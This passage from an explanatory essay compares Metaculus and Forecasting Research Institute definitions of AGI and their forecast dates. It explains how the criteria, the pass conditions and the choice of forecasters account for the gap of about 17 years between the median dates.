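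| Metaculus, general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound; assemble a model car from instructions; score at least 75% in every subject of a 57-subject exam and 90% on average; solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

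These definitions require much more even performance than the law or the contracts do. A system that scored 96 per cent in 56 of the exam's 57 subjects and 60 per cent in the other would average over 95 per cent and still not meet the general question's criteria. Both Metaculus questions also require success on every item in the list, so success on one item can't make up for failure on another. But the lists are short, and a system with no long-term memory might pass every test on them.

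Metaculus also requires a single unified system. In the wording Matuschak quotes, the system must not be "cobbled together" from subsystems for the separate tasks, and should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question. This requires flexibility, and it excludes the program Legg and Hutter imagined, which passes an IQ test by using separate routines.

It doesn't exclude a system whose developers trained it for the listed tests. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes one language model on exam mathematics, pronoun questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model would be unified because the same weights would handle all three, but it might be no better at anything else. Chollet's objection applies here, because developers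 can produce skill at specific tests through training. The weak question limits practice at the game to 100 hours of play but sets no similar limit for the other tests.

The Turing test is harder to prepare for because the judges can ask about anything. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four weak criteria because it alone has an opponent, who can look for the system's weaknesses. Later events mostly support this. Models now do extremely well in mathematics exams, but the weak question was still open in July 2026, more than a year after judges in one experiment usually took GPT-4.5 for a human. That experiment didn't follow the rules of the Loebner Prize, which the question uses as its standard. The Loebner contest has ended, so the question may have stayed open partly because nobody was running the right test.

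Requiring a system to meet every criterion on a list also makes the forecast date later. Suppose each of four criteria has an 80 per cent chance of being met by 2028. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four will be met by then is only 41 per cent, so the median date for the whole list is later than 2028 even though the median for each criterion is earlier. If the same advance would satisfy all four, the probability could be as high as 80 per cent.

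A credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria can settle the general question, as can a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era wouldn't be enough, since he made no claim about model cars or the other tests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the test is whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

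The choice of definition would greatly affect when OpenAI's promise to help a rival applies. If the July medians hold, the chance of weakly general AI arriving within two years passes 50% in August 2026, and the chance of the general system doing so passes 50% in October 2030. Under the institute's definition, this happens no earlier than about 2048 by the experts' median, or 2045 by the superforecasters'. These forecasts cover any developer, so a particular project has a lower chance and would pass 50% later. The table has no such forecast for the Charter's own definition.

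### Definitions, forecasters and conditions

The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates probably comes mostly from the questions' different definitions. By the same date, about 1,800 people had forecast the weak question and about 1,900 the general one. The two groups may include different people, but there is no obvious reason why those who answered the general question would be much more cautious.

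The gap of roughly 17 years between October 2032 and 2050 is much harder to explain, because the definition, the forecasters and the conditions all differ.

The condition makes the gap look smaller than it is. The institute's median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent, and 2050 is the median date only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of roughly half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, by 2050, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The date at which the chance reaches 50 per cent must be later. The Metaculus dates have no such condition, so on equal terms the gap would be wider than 17 years.

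The institute's definition is easier to meet than the general Metaculus question in one way, because it doesn't require a robot, whereas the Metaculus question requires a machine that can assemble a model car. But the institute's definition is stricter in covering every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession in which good people still beat the machine, perhaps psychotherapy or diplomacy, would delay the date. It also compares AI with the 90th percentile of professionals, whereas the Metaculus question mostly sets fixed pass marks on exams. Someone could easily expect AI to pass the Metaculus tests in 2032 and to need another decade or more to beat the 90th percentile in every such profession.

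Who makes the forecasts may matter as much as the definition they use. In the institute's survey, experts and superforecasters differed by only three years when they used the same definition, but both groups may be more cautious than the people who choose to forecast AI on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. If that is right, some of the 17-year gap reflects the experts' caution and would remain even if everyone used the same definition.

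Asking the Metaculus forecasters the institute's question, including its condition, would separate these causes. A median of 2036 would mean that most of the gap came from who was answering, while a median of 2048 would mean that nearly all of it came from the definition.
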